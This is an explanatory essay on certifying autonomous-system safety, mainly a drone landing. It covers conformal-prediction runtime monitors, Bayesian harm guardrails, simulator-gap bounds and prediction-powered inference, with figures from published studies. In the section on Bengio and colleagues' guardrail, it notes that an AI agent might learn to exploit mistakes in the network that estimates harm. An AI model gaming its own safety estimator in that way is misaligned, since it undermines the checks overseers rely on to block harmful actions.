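Forecasting the next two seconds of a landing in progress is easier than generating a whole 50-second landing with a world model, because the forecast starts from the latest real pictures and has less time to accumulate errors. Engineers can use such forecasts to issue short-term certificates during the flight. At step 600, for example, a monitoring program uses the observations so far to predict the next 40 steps and estimate whether the drone will stay in its corridor until step 640. Depending on the estimate, the drone continues, hands control to a pilot or a simpler backup controller, or stops the landing and climbs away.

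Every forecast is somewhat wrong, so the program needs an error margin. Conformal prediction can supply one for any predictor. A poor predictor gets a wide margin, which makes certificates harder to obtain but doesn't make them less valid.

### How conformal prediction sets the margin

Suppose engineers have 999 calibration landings that they did not use to train the predictor. The landings are independent and come from the same distribution as future landings, under the same controller.

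1. For each landing, the engineers give the predictor the observations up to step 600, and it predicts the drone's distance from the centre line at steps 601 to 640.
2. They compare the predictions with the true distances and record the largest error over the 40 steps. This is the landing's *score*.
3. They sort the n scores and take as the margin C the one with rank p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and δ = 0.05, p is 950, so C is the 950th smallest score.
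4. In a new landing, the program computes the predicted robustness, which is 2 metres minus the largest predicted distance. It clears the next 40 steps only if the predicted robustness exceeds C.

The new landing also has a score, which is still unknown. Since all 1,000 landings come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 lowest, and so no larger than C. In that case, no true distance exceeds its prediction by more than C, and a landing the program has cleared stays in the corridor.

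If C is 0.3 metres and the largest predicted distance is 1.5 metres, the predicted robustness is 0.5 and the program clears the drone. If the largest predicted distance is 1.8 metres, the predicted robustness is 0.2, which is below C, so the program does not clear the drone even though the predicted path stays inside the corridor.

The score has to be the largest error over the whole stretch, because a margin that holds with 95% probability only at each individual step could fail somewhere in the 40 steps much more than 5% of the time. The method also needs enough calibration runs for the chosen δ, at least 19 for a 95% margin and 999 for a 99.9% margin. With exactly that many, C is the largest error in the set. With fewer, the rank p is higher than n, so the margin is infinite and the program never clears anything.

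### Forecasting whether a formula will hold

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues applied this method to signal temporal logic in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. The direct version, one of two they give, scores each forecast by the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. Only forecasts that overestimate robustness get a positive score, so underestimates don't widen the margin.

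The indirect version computes a separate margin for the state at every future step, then finds the lowest robustness that these margins allow. By the union bound, each of the H steps gets an error rate of δ/H. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, the rate is 0.00025 per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The benefit is that engineers can see which part of the specification is at risk and when.

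Both versions were tested on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, or 200 steps. With 5,680 calibration flights, the indirect version's formula selects the largest calibration error at every step. The direct margin held in 96 of 100 test flights, and neither version cleared a flight that then went too low. A test in a driving simulator had only 200 calibration runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers, too few for the indirect version. Across two specifications, the direct margin held in 92 to 98 of every 100 test runs, and the program wrongly cleared at most two of every 100.

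### What a 95% guarantee leaves out

The 5% error rate limits how often the program clears a landing that then fails, as a share of all landings, cleared or not. In 1,000 landings, this should happen at most about 50 times. If the program clears 900 of them, at most about 5.6% of the cleared landings fail. If it clears only 100, half of those could fail without contradicting the guarantee. A pilot who has just received a clearance wants to know the chance of failure given that clearance, which the basic method does not bound.

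Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, report error rates that depend on which moments are counted. Their program estimates from images whether a driving rule has held over the last few steps, not whether it will hold in the future. They set the error rate at 10% and tested the program on recorded traffic, drawn as small overhead pictures. For one rule, the program certified 32.6% of moments as safe. It was wrong about 8.6% of those, or 2.8% of all moments. For another rule, 98.5% of its certifications were correct, but cars seldom broke that rule, and the program still certified 31.9% of the moments when they did.

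Rare failures cause a similar problem for the drone. If it fails once in 1,000 landings, a program that clears every landing without checking anything is wrong 0.1% of the time and meets a 5% limit. The program's error rate has to be well below the drone's failure probability to be much evidence of safety.

The guarantee also averages over conditions. If 5% of landings happen in fog, every forecast in fog can be wrong while the 95% guarantee still holds. Engineers can calibrate a separate 95% margin for fog if they have at least 19 foggy landings, but they can't do this for every combination of wind, light and roof.

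The 95% success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a given set of 999 landings, the margin's true success rate is typically within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, and with 200 runs it is within about 3. An engineer who wants a separate confidence level can treat the margin as a value-at-risk bound on the prediction error. For 95% confidence, the binomial rule then selects about the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th.

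A margin calibrated at step 600 covers only a forecast made at step 600, but a program that checks repeatedly during a landing can be wrong at any of its checks. Hoxha and colleagues compared a guarantee for one random moment of a run with a guarantee for all its moments together. For the second, they used each run's largest error as the score. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, with a rule covering the last 16 steps, the stronger guarantee increased the margin from 0.56 to 5.61 and reduced the share of moments that the program could certify from 87.4% to 36.5%.

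### Estimating the chance of safety from images

A program could also output a probability, such as a 93% chance that the drone will be safe two seconds from now. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin tried to predict this probability from camera images alone, without knowing the system's position or equations of motion (*How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, 2023). Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin later added newer network designs and a physical test (*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, 2025).

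They compared two kinds of predictor. A *monolithic* predictor is a single network that maps recent images directly to a verdict of safe or unsafe. A *composite* predictor works in stages, like a world model. An encoder compresses each image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers. A forecaster predicts the latent states some steps ahead, and an evaluator classifies the result as safe or unsafe. In the 2023 version, a decoder turned the predicted latent state back into an image before the evaluator classified it. The 2025 version also includes evaluators that read the latent state directly.

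The three benchmarks were a simulated racing car that must stay on its track, a simulated cart that must keep its pole within 6 degrees of upright, and the Donkey Car, a small physical car that must keep to the right-hand lane. The table compares a monolithic network with the composite design that did best on the racing car. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that are right with the share of safe outcomes that the predictor recognises. A perfect score is 100. A missed danger is an unsafe outcome that the predictor labelled safe.

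| Benchmark | Steps ahead | F1, monolithic | F1, composite | Missed dangers, monolithic | Missed dangers, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 27% | 18% |
| Racing car | 180 | 73.8 | 79.0 | 54% | 36% |
| Pole on a cart | 10 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 8% | 4% |
| Pole on a cart | 30 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 34% | 28% |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 26% | 32% |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 43% | 42% |

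Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better than monolithic ones over long horizons because the forecaster learns how the system moves. The racing-car results support this, but on the other two benchmarks the best composite design only tied with the monolithic network at the longest horizon. Both kinds of predictor became much less accurate as the horizon grew. At 180 steps, even the better racing-car predictor in the table missed more than a third of the dangers.

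One reason is that forecast images look different from real ones. On the racing car, an image evaluator scored 99.6 on ordinary images but 63.9 on strongly distorted forecasts, and it classified 53% of the unsafe distorted images as safe. The team reduced that error rate to 7% by adjusting the evaluator during operation until its answers agreed across several altered copies of the same image.

The team then calibrated the predicted chances so that outcomes given a 90% chance would occur about 90% of the time. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into bins and comparing each bin's average predicted chance with its share of safe outcomes. For the monolithic network at the longest horizon, standard corrections reduced the average difference from 0.139 to 0.009 on the racing car and from 0.280 to 0.075 on the Donkey Car. For another network on the Donkey Car, the difference stayed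 at 0.235.

The last step uses conformal prediction to bound the remaining difference in each bin. The team repeatedly resamples the bin's stored data, computes the difference each time, ranks the results, and takes a quantile as the bound. The bound averaged 0.092 for the racing car, so at that average a predicted chance of 90% corresponds to a range of about 81% to 99%. In tests, the bounds held slightly more often than the intended 95% of the time.

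These bounds apply to the average of a bin, not to individual forecasts. Strictly, the theorem covers only further redraws from the same stored data, so the evidence for new drives comes from the tests. The predicted event also differs from the drone's specification. The networks predict whether the system will be safe *at* step k, so a car that leaves the track at step 50 and returns by step 60 counts as safe at step 60. A drone certificate would need labels that record whether the system stayed safe for the whole stretch.

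### When the certificate changes the flight

Conformal prediction assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) relaxes this assumption by widening the margin, which can also allow for limited simulator error. Acting on a certificate can break the assumption.

If the program can only end a landing, the old calibration still applies. Each landing goes exactly as it would have without the program until the program ends it, so ending some landings cannot add false clearances. The calibration landings no longer represent the drone's flights once the certificate influences the steering. For example, the controller might keep farther from the edge when the margin is wide. The drone then visits different states, where the predictor makes different errors.

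In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a margin calculated from safe runs leads to certain failure. A system moves along a line, starts somewhere between 0 and 1, and must not fall below 0. The engineers' model predicts that positive commands move the system up, but they actually move it down. The calibration controller always gives the command −0.3, so the real system moves up and every run is safe.

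The model's errors in these runs are large, and the 90% margin is about 1.34. A new controller uses the wrong model and this margin to try to keep the system away from 0. It issues a large positive command, which pushes the real system down. From every starting point, the system falls below 0 within two seconds. A wider margin would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

Their remedy is to change the controller in small rounds. In each round, they run the current controller, which uses margin r_now, and compute the ranked quantile q of its largest model errors. The next margin must satisfy

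r_next ≥ q + κ |r_next − r_now|

where κ limits how much the largest model error can change for each unit of change in the margin. For example, with r_now = 1, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid next margin is about 0.85. The extra 0.05 covers the errors that the change of controller might add. If κ is below one third, the margins settle close to a value that matches the errors of the controller using it. The theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, however, so a 50-second landing would probably need an estimate from data, which lowers the confidence level.

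They tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a maze of 17 obstacles, with a target of covering the model error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once and never updated covered it in only 66.8% of runs. A margin recalculated each round without the extra term covered it in 87.2%, and the full method in 99.8%. The vehicle avoided all the obstacles under all three methods, including the two that missed the target.

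### Adjusting the margin during a run

The margin can also change during a run. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a world model predicts the next latent state, and an encoder then infers the actual latent state from the new camera image. The margin widens if the prediction error exceeded it and can shrink otherwise. The program looks for the most dangerous latent state within the margin, and a backup controller takes over if that state is too unsafe.

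One test of this method used a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Cars with earlier safety filters hit an obstacle. One of these filters measures disagreement among several predictors, which stayed low even though the predictions were wrong. The new method detected the prediction error directly, and the car steered away in time.

The guarantee needs no assumption about where the data come from, but it covers only the long-run share of steps at which the error exceeds the margin. Over T steps, the basic method keeps this share within

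( max(α, 1 − α) + λ ) / (Tλ)

of a target α, where λ sets how quickly the margin adapts. With α and λ both 0.05, the share over a 1,000-step landing can reach 7%. Those 70 steps may all come in a row, which gives the drone 3.5 seconds with a wrong margin. Cao and Bansal also cap the margin to avoid extreme caution, and they use calibration runs to choose the cap, so their full guarantee again assumes that the new run resembles those runs.

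A monitoring program can also fail along with the system it checks. If low sun blinds the only camera, the controller, the forecast and the observed error all depend on the same bad pictures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may share sensors, latent states or clocks, and says researchers should state which parts they assume to be independent. For the drone, a separate height and position sensor might improve safety more than a better forecast from the same camera.

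### A bound across plausible hypotheses

Conformal prediction relies on past runs that resemble the next one, which may not exist for an AI system in an unfamiliar situation. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose considering many hypotheses about how the world works and rejecting an action if it would be too dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one. They compare the hypotheses to the theories of committee members, all of which fit the evidence. If nobody knows which member is right, the safest course is to use the highest estimate of harm.

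Each hypothesis starts with a *prior*, a weight that expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive. Its *posterior* is the prior multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, rescaled so that all the posteriors add up to 1. The method ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes its own weight and the weights of all the hypotheses above it. For the drone at step 600, there might be three hypotheses:

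| Hypothesis | Posterior | Fraction of running total | Probability of leaving the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Strong gusts | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Sun about to blind the camera | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.1, the method keeps the first two hypotheses and gives a bound of 0.01. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and gives 0.3. Averaging over the hypotheses gives 0.018.

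The main theorem states which α is small enough. If α < δ × (prior of the true hypothesis), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P( harm | true hypothesis ) ≤ max P( harm | hypothesis i ), over all the hypotheses i that the method keeps

Like the proof for barrier certificates, this proof uses a supermartingale, here 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. Its expected value never rises, so the posterior has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. Otherwise, the posterior always stays above α. Since the running total never exceeds 1, the method then always keeps the true hypothesis, and the maximum can't be lower than the true probability of harm.

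If the three drone hypotheses had equal priors, a δ of 0.05 would require α to be below 0.017. The bound would then be 0.3, and the more convenient bound of 0.01 would not be guaranteed.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the engineer knows a lower bound on its prior probability. It also assumes exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for a rich set of hypotheses about the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but point out that an AI agent might learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. A second theorem, for independent data, doesn't require α but applies only after an unspecified number of observations.

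The experiment is a game with ten possible actions, each with a known list of ten features. A hidden list of zeros and ones determines which features bring a reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all have equal priors. The reward also varies randomly, and if it exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. The agent therefore seeks high rewards but must avoid any above the threshold. A guardrail rejects every action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a set limit.

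Over 10,000 games of up to 25 actions, a guardrail with α near 1 rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were few and reward was low. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the hypotheses. With 1,024 equal priors and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005. The guarantee therefore probably applies only where the guardrail is too cautious to be useful, at least in this game.

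### Expiry and renewal

A certificate issued at step 600 expires at step 640, so covering a whole landing takes 25 consecutive certificates. If each permits a 5% error rate, the union bound on the chance of at least one error per landing is 125%, which guarantees nothing. If each certificate's error rate were exactly 5% and the errors were independent, 72% of landings would contain at least one false clearance. The drone may still fail only once in 1,000 landings, but these certificates can't establish a rate that low.

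To limit false clearances to 0.001 per landing, each of the 25 certificates needs an error rate of 0.00004, which takes at least 24,999 calibration landings. Counting failures can establish the same limit at 95% confidence with only about 3,000 failure-free landings, so short certificates are mainly useful for stopping a particular landing that is going wrong.

An engineer can avoid splitting the error rate by using one score for the whole landing, the largest error in any of its 25 forecasts. A limit of 0.001 then requires only 999 calibration landings. But the margin is the largest forecast error across all 999 landings, which may be so wide that the program can't clear even good landings.

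In the method of Bengio and colleagues, δ covers all decisions together, so renewing the certificate does not use it up, but the permitted harm still accumulates. In their game, many explosions occurred even with a guardrail that used the true hypothesis and allowed a 10% risk per action. They calculate that 25 actions at that risk have about a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

The program also has to renew the certificate before the old one expires, because the drone needs time to react. If climbing away takes 20 steps, the program must try by step 620 to renew the certificate issued at step 600. If it cannot, the drone has 20 certified steps left to begin its climb. Renewing early doubles the number of checks to about 50 per landing and halves the error rate allowed for each.

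*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that a program should check during operation whether the observations are fresh, the world model still applies, evidence supports the risk bound, and the backup is still feasible. A drone at 1.9 metres in a strong wind may no longer be able to climb away safely, even if the forecast is accurate. The climb needs its own certificate, with calibration runs that start near the edge of the corridor. Ordinary landings provide few such runs. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing failed handovers as well, and measuring how often the system remains available. If each of 50 checks independently has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, the drone needlessly abandons 39% of its landings.

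## What does simulator error do to a certificate?

Calibration landings that start near the edge of the corridor are scarce, so engineers would probably simulate them, as they do most of the runs used to compute a binomial bound. A certificate built on simulated runs applies to the real drone only if the engineers can put an upper limit on the gap between the simulator and reality. Allowing for that gap weakens the certificate, sometimes so much that it no longer guarantees anything.

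### Adding the gap to the bound

The simplest limit is a number α such that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. Vincent and colleagues prove that the binomial bound then becomes

p̄(α) = max { q : B(k; n, q − α) ≥ δ } = p̄ + α

at the same confidence level. With 3,000 failure-free landings and α = 0.02, the drone's bound rises from 0.001 to 0.021. A million failure-free landings would lower it to 0.020003, and no amount of simulation can bring it below 0.02.

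Simulator error can invalidate a certificate only when the simulator understates the risk of failure. If a drone crashes more often in the simulator than in reality, the bound on its crash probability is cautious but still valid.

For a measurement such as the drone's greatest distance from the centre line, α limits how much the simulator can overstate the share of landings that stay within any given distance. A bound on the real value-at-risk at level τ must therefore use the simulated value-at-risk at level τ + α. With α = 0.02, the distance that covers 99% of simulated landings covers at least 97% of real ones. A bound for 99.9% of real landings would have to cover 101.9% of simulated ones, which is impossible.

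If an engineer ignores the gap between simulation and reality, the certificate's true confidence is lower than its stated confidence, and extra simulation makes this worse. For example, the drone might fail once in 2,000 simulated landings but once in 1,000 real ones. By the formula of Vincent and colleagues, a "95%" bound from 3,000 simulated landings is then false 22% of the time. With 30,000 landings it is false 92% of the time, because more simulated landings bring the bound closer to the simulated failure rate, which is half the real one.

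Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated Ant, using a second simulation with a different spread of starting positions to represent reality. They built bounds with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and each held at the required confidence whenever the true increase in failures was no larger than its α. They acknowledge that choosing α for a real robot may be difficult.

### How small errors per step add up

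Engineers may know the simulator's error in a single step better than its error over a whole landing. A common measure of this error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It equals half the area between their density curves, ½ ∫ |P(x) − Q(x)| dx.

Let d be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, over all the states the drone can be in. With d = 0.0001, the effect on a landing follows in four steps:

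1. Start a simulated and a real landing in the same state. The two distributions of the next state overlap in all but 0.0001 of their probability, so we can draw the two next states jointly in a way that makes them identical with probability 0.9999.
2. As long as the two landings are in the same state, repeat the draw.
3. After T steps, the landings have never separated with probability at least (1 − d)^T, which is 0.905 for 1,000 steps.
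4. Landings that never separate have the same outcome, so only the remaining 0.095 can make the failure probabilities differ.

Hence

| p_real − p_sim | ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^T ≤ dT

| Distance per step | Largest possible gap after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 |

Kearns and Singh proved the original result of this kind, the *simulation lemma*, in 2002. It concerns the total reward a learning agent collects rather than the probability of a crash. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual proof adds up the errors of all the steps, and over a long horizon the sum can exceed 1, the total probability. At a distance of 0.001 per step, addition gives a gap of 1 for the drone's landing, so the bound is uninformative. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, as above, and prove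 that their bound is the best possible. For example, a drone that never leaves its corridor in simulation, but leaves it with probability 0.0001 at every real step, reaches the full gap of 0.095 that the bound allows.

Total variation can be large even when the simulator is nearly accurate. If the simulator and the real drone are both deterministic, and the simulator places the drone a millimetre from its real position, the total variation distance is 1 and the lemma gives no useful bound. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors mainly because their total variation error is already large in a single step. A model with a small total variation error would generate realistic observations most of the time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports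 that some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time to limit compounding errors.

### When the errors stay small

Feedback can stop errors in position from accumulating. Suppose the simulator misplaces the drone by 1 millimetre at every step, in the same direction. If nothing corrects the difference, the simulated and real paths are 1 metre apart after 1,000 steps. If the controller removes 5% of any deviation per step, the difference settles at 1/0.05 = 20 millimetres. But if deviations grow by 1% per step, the difference passes 2 metres after about 306 steps. A simulator that is adequate for a stable drone can therefore be useless for an unstable one.

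Errors also matter less in states the drone seldom visits. In the three-state example, the drone spends about 11 of its 1,000 steps near the edge. If the simulator is wrong only there, by 0.0001 per step, the failure probabilities differ by at most about 11 × 0.0001 = 0.0011, instead of 0.095.

### Requiring a safety margin

If the real path stays close to the simulated one, a simulated landing with room to spare implies a safe real landing. Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that under every permitted condition, the largest distance between the real and simulated paths is at most e with probability at least 1 − λ. They also need a constant L that limits how much the robustness score can change when the path moves by one unit. If the lowest simulated score h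 over all the conditions satisfies

h ≥ L · e

then the real system meets its specification with probability at least 1 − λ under each condition. For the drone, L is 1, because moving the whole path by 0.3 metres changes the score by at most 0.3. If 95% of real landings stay within 0.3 metres of their simulated versions, and the worst simulated landing has a score of 0.4, at least 95% of real landings stay in the corridor.

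Akella and colleagues applied this to a Segway that had to keep its tilt below 0.7 radians while driving to one goal on a grid and then switching to another. A search program looked for the two goals and the switching time that gave the lowest simulated score. The lowest score it found was 0.225, which it reached after about 125 of its 300 tests. They also recorded 300 pairs of real and simulated runs and found that the error, measured almost entirely on the tilt, was at most 0.125 in 95% of them. Since 0.225 exceeds 0.125, they concluded that the Segway is safe with probability at least 0.95 for any choice of goals. In seven real runs with the worst goals, the Segway stayed within the limit.

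Those seven runs are weak support, because alone they show only that the failure probability is below 35% at 95% confidence. The 95% in the theorem comes directly from the recorded errors and has no separate confidence level. The theorem also requires the error limit to hold for each choice of goals, but the 300 pairs support it only for the recorded mixture of goals.

### Widening the conformal margin

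For forecasts during a landing, the engineer can widen the conformal margin to allow for simulated calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* assumes that the total variation distance between simulated and real runs is at most a known number s. The margin is then the calibration score with rank

⌈ (n + 1)(1 − δ + s) ⌉

instead of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The scores themselves need no separate limit, since a quantity computed from a run cannot differ more between the two distributions than the runs do.

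With 999 calibration landings and a permitted error rate of δ = 0.05, a shift of 0.02 moves the margin from the 950th smallest score to the 970th, and a shift of 0.049 moves it to the largest. At a shift of 0.05, the formula requires a 1,000th score, which doesn't exist, so the margin becomes infinite and the program never clears a landing. More calibration data cannot help once the shift reaches δ.

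Simulator error accumulates over the steps of a simulation. A distance of 0.0001 per step can grow to 0.062 by step 640, which is too much for a 5% error rate. The engineer can avoid most of this accumulation by starting each simulation from the recorded state of a real landing at step 600. Only 40 simulated steps then contribute, so the distance is at most 0.004 and the margin moves to the 954th score.

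*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) reports a test with a shift of up to 0.142 and a target of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target, but the wider margin met it. The formula above puts the wider margin at roughly the 94% point of the calibration scores, so an uncertain simulator leads to many more refusals.

### Limits that depend on the state

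A simulator may be accurate in open air and poor in the last half metre of a landing, where air from the rotors rebounds off the roof. A single number for the gap has to cover the worst place, so it is too cautious everywhere else. A *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u) gives a separate limit for each state x and command u. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, require for every component of the state that

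| average next state in the simulator − next state in the model | ≤ γ(x, u)

The "model" here is a short set of equations, and a detailed simulator with random noise stands in for the real system. Despite the title, none of the data come from a real robot, and the team leaves that to future work. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents the function with a neural network and also uses detailed simulators as the reference.

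To find γ, Sangeerth and colleagues choose a grid of states and try every command at each one. They simulate one step of each combination 1,000 times, average the results and compare the average with the equations. They then fit a function that lies above all the differences, and raise it to allow for sampling error and for the states between grid points. Finally, they design a controller that works for the equations under any disturbance up to γ.

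Their main test used a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. A controller from their earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller did not collide in 1,000 runs, and the team states a guarantee of 95.95%. For a pendulum that had to stay within set limits, they state a guarantee of 93.8%.

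The guarantee is weaker than these percentages suggest, because it concerns the average path. If a drone veers 3 metres left in half its landings and 3 metres right in the other half, its average path runs down the centre line even though every landing fails. The proof also bounds the sampling error for only one state and command at a time, while a run depends on many states and commands at once.

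The size of the published function is also puzzling. It allows an error of about 0.112 in each position coordinate per 0.01-second step, but the robot moves at most 0.01 in that time. I find it hard to see how any controller could be sure of reaching a target if each step might push the robot back eleven times as far as it can drive. The zero collisions are a good sign for the controller, but I would not count them as evidence for the bound.

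### Valid for one controller, wrong for another

A limit on the gap that engineers measure with one controller may not hold for the next. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a simulator called SIMPLER that closely reproduces the scenes of real robot experiments, and its results correlated strongly with real ones for the controllers they tried. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, then compared SIMPLER with a real robot arm for six general-purpose controllers, with 50 trials each. One task, in a scene that SIMPLER already included, was to put a plastic eggplant in a basket:

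| Controller | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 1 |
| Open π₀ | 45 | 7 |
| Octo | 6 | 0 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |
| SuSIE | 7 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 10 | 38 |

An engineer who checked the simulator with OpenVLA would have found no gap between simulated and real performance. For Open π₀, the simulated trials give a 95% upper bound of about 0.20 on the failure probability, but the real robot failed 86% of the time. The policy that performed best in simulation was also not the one that performed best on the real robot.

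On the reverse task, moving the eggplant from the basket to the sink, the simulator instead underestimated Open π₀, which succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. Zhou and colleagues had added this task to SIMPLER themselves, so the result for moving the eggplant into the basket is the fairer test of the original simulator. That error is also more dangerous, because the simulator overestimated success. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulator's usefulness is "policy dependent" ("policy" is this field's word for a controller).

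The simulation lemma helps to explain such results. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* discusses a version in which the one-step error has to be small on average over the states that the controller under test visits. A different controller visits different states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a version for learned models that adds a term for the difference between the controller under test and the one that collected the training data. For example, if the old drone controller descends at half a metre per second and the new one at two, the new one may sink into its own downwash, which the old recordings never captured. Lobel and Parr's version avoids this dependence on the controller by requiring a small error in every state, but that is much harder to establish.

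### Measuring the gap takes the data it was meant to save

All these corrections need a number that describes the real world, and when failures are rare, getting that number takes many real trials. Suppose the simulated drone never fails and the engineer wants to show that α is at most 0.001. The direct way is to fly 3,000 real landings without a failure, but those landings would certify the drone without the simulator. Bounding the gap for the whole distribution of distances takes even more landings. By a standard inequality that Vincent and colleagues use for other bounds, estimating that distribution to within 0.001 takes about 1.5 million real landings.

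The Segway experiment has the same difficulty. If the Segway kept within its tilt limit in all 300 real runs, the binomial bound puts its failure probability below 1% at 95% confidence, without any simulation. The theorem gave 5%. But unlike an average over real runs, the theorem addresses the worst choice of goals.

For some robots, collecting real data is practical. Zhou and colleagues' system resets the scene and scores each attempt automatically. It completed about 850 trials in a day with three human interventions, so 3,000 trials would take less than four days. However, in a check of 50 trials, the system scored three failures as successes, so someone would have to review the recordings before using the results to certify a failure rate of one in a thousand. Real trials are less practical for a drone that breaks when it fails.

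An engineer can avoid the circularity by using knowledge of how the system works. If the equations of flight are right and only the drone's mass, drag and motor delay are uncertain, bench tests can measure these without crashing the drone. The engineer then simulates landings with the worst values in the measured ranges. This is probably the best option for the drone's mechanical parts, but it works only if the list of possible errors is complete. For robot arms, Zhou and colleagues list contact, friction, delays, sensor noise, texture and lighting among the sources of simulator error, and the last two matter most to a camera.

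Another approach is to measure something that varies in every landing instead of waiting for failures. Each real landing shows how far the drone strayed from its simulated path, so 300 landings give 300 useful measurements even if none fails. However, it is hard to estimate from these measurements how often rare, large deviations occur. If the deviations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, about 6 in 100,000 landings deviate by more than 0.4 metres. A distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) gives about 5 in 1,000, or about 75 times as many. Under that distribution, 300 landings would still include no such deviation about a quarter of the time, so the data might not be enough to tell which distribution is right.

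Engineers can also make the simulator harsher than reality, with stronger gusts and a noisier camera, so that α is zero or less. When Vincent and colleagues gave a simulated robot less starting noise in "reality" than in the simulator, their bound held more often than required. But a simulator that exaggerates the wind and omits the low sun is harsh in one respect and lenient in another. The error can also differ between controllers. SIMPLER was too harsh on MiniVLA and too lenient on Open π₀ in the same task, so a new controller needs some real trials even if the simulator was harsher than reality for every earlier one.

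## How can a few real trials correct a biased simulator?

Engineers can correct a simulator's average by repeating each real trial in the simulator. They don't have to assume any limit on the gap between the simulator and reality, which helps because a few dozen real trials are far too few to prove a small limit.

Suppose an early prototype of the drone fails often. Engineers simulate 10,000 landings, and 12% of them fail. They then fly 60 real landings and recreate each one in the simulator, with the same starting position, wind and light. They find that 15 of the real landings (25%) and 9 of the recreated ones (15%) fail. The simulator underestimates the failure rate by 10 percentage points on these pairs, so the engineers add 10 points to the 12% and estimate that the drone fails in 22% of its landings.

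### Prediction-powered inference

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine-learning predictions. For example, astronomers might classify a few galaxies by eye and leave the rest to a vision model. In robot testing, the simulator supplies the predictions.

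Let X be a scenario, Y the real outcome in that scenario and f(X) the simulated one. With n pairs and N extra simulated scenarios, the estimate of the average real outcome is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ_{j=1..N} f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ_{i=1..n} ( Y_i − f(X_i) )

The first term is the simulator's average, and the second, the *rectifier*, is the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes. If the pairs and the extra scenarios come from the same distribution, the first term has expected value E[f(X)] and the second has E[Y] − E[f(X)]. These add up to E[Y] for any f, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator decides each landing by coin toss, though a simulator that poor would make it noisier.

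The example also shows why adding simulation can give a better estimate than the 60 real landings alone. The simulated twins of those landings failed 15% of the time, while simulated landings in general failed 12% of the time, so the engineers probably drew slightly harder conditions than usual. The method therefore lowers the estimated failure rate from the 25% seen in the real landings to 22%. This adjustment only makes sense if conditions that make real landings harder also make simulated landings fail more often.

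### When the simulator helps

The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

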